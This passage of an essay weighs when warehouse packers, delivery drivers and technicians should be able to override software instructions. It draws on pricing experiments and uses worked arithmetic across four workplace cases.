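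Experience may matter as well. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers did not start using this power for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of expensive drugs. Gies Business (2024) reported that sales revenue fell as customers went elsewhere, but that the losses were not significant among experienced managers. If workers also take two months to start using an override, a two-week trial could miss its benefits and harms.

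A company can also let workers override some decisions and not others. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) describe a second experiment at the fashion retailer Zalando, on 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every price change that staff proposed lowered revenue and had no significant effect on profit, but blocking only the more promising half lowered profit. They ranked the proposals by the difference in profit margin that Zalando's own software predicted between the human price and the algorithm's price.

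That method could fail at a packing bench. If the software has the wrong height for a lamp, it will predict that a bigger box is wasteful and block the packer's override, even though the packer is right. Ranking overrides by the results of similar past overrides would be safer.

Manual workers might catch more errors than these office staff did, because they can often check an instruction on the spot. But they also have to do the physical work an instruction requires, which gives them a reason to override it that the office staff didn't have.

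### Four cases

The rule and the argument for discretion support different powers in different jobs.

| Case | Stop | Do something else | Change the plan for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A packer's box | Yes | Yes | Report the error for someone to check |
| A driver's stop order | Yes | Yes, for reasons he can see | No |
| A live electrical panel | Yes, without approval | No | Suspend the instruction, but not replace it |
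| A detour that delays others | Yes, if the planned route is unsafe | Ask first | No |

#### The packer's box

The packer is holding the lamp, and her choice of box affects only one parcel. Suppose she catches 80% of the boxes that are too small, and each catch saves 15 minutes of dealing with a broken item. She also chooses a larger box than necessary on 20% of the orders where the software was right, and each of these wastes the equivalent of one minute. Even with that waste, her overrides are worth allowing if more than 1.6% of the recommended boxes are too small.

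Some overrides may also save cardboard. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that Alibaba's algorithm did not account for whether items could be folded or compressed, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended.

The company would get little from making a supervisor approve the worker's choice. It should be slower to let her change the lamp's record for every bench, because her lamp may be damaged or badly assembled, and someone can measure another one first.

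#### The driver's stop order

A driver at a closed street also has good information. But drivers who can reorder their stops freely may go to the nearest one next, as the couriers in Shanghai tended to do. In the earlier example with five parcels, going to Ben's house after Ann's adds 6 km to the whole route, or 12 minutes at 30 km/h.

Suppose the driver overrides 80% of wrong instructions, saving 20 minutes each time, but also overrides 30% of correct ones, losing 12 minutes each time. Letting him override freely saves time overall only if more than 18% of the instructions are wrong. If he overrides only for things he can see, such as a closed street or a locked shop, he might override 60% of wrong instructions and 2% of correct ones. Overriding would then save time overall if more than 2% of the instructions were wrong.

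One departure can also make later instructions less useful. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show mathematically that even rare deviations can make a series of linked decisions perform far worse than either the algorithm or the person's old method. This can happen because the algorithm chooses each step on the assumption that the person will follow the rest. Recalculating the route after an override doesn't always help. Once the driver has gone to Ben's, no order of the remaining stops brings the total back below 28 km. The app should therefore show him "adds 6 km" before he decides, but still let him go.

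#### The technician and the live panel

A technician gets an instruction through his headset to open an electrical panel. The software has logged the power as switched off, but his tester shows that the panel is live. He should be able to stop immediately, without an expert's permission or a mark against his record.

A technician's right to stop work would be worth protecting even if he were very cautious. If he recognised 60% of the dangers but also stopped at one safe panel in 20, losing 15 minutes each time, the injuries prevented would still outweigh the lost time as long as more than one panel in 320,000 would injure him. This uses the same invented value for an injury.

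A worker shouldn't be free to improvise a way of doing the repair with the power on. The argument for letting him stop work doesn't justify letting him override a safeguard. If the software tells him to keep the panel closed and he thinks it is safe to open, a mistake could kill him, so someone qualified should confirm that the power is off before he opens it.

The case also supports giving the worker limited power over other people's instructions. If the same faulty record has gone to 50 technicians, he should be able to suspend the step for all of them. A false alarm that delays each of them by 15 minutes would use up 750 minutes in total, far less than the 400,000 minutes assigned to one injury. Someone who can check a new step should do so before it replaces the old one.

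#### The detour that delays others

A driver is on his way to meet three colleagues who will take some of his parcels. He notices two of his own customers nearby. Serving them first would save him nine minutes later in the day, but each colleague would wait six minutes, or 18 minutes in total. The detour would therefore waste nine minutes overall, even though it seems like a good idea to the driver.

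He has judged the streets correctly but left out a burden on other people, so he will tend to count a right instruction as wrong. More experience of the area won't correct this. Xu's test fails too, because a company that could see everything he sees would still send him to the meeting first.

Here, the decision belongs with a dispatcher or with software that knows where all four vans are. If the app showed "three drivers waiting", the driver might not want to make the detour. He should still be able to refuse a flooded road without asking. The company also needs a default for when the dispatcher doesn't answer within a couple of minutes. If the detour would only save the driver time, he should keep to the plan. If the planned road is closed, he should take the quickest safe way to the meeting, because waiting for permission would delay everyone.
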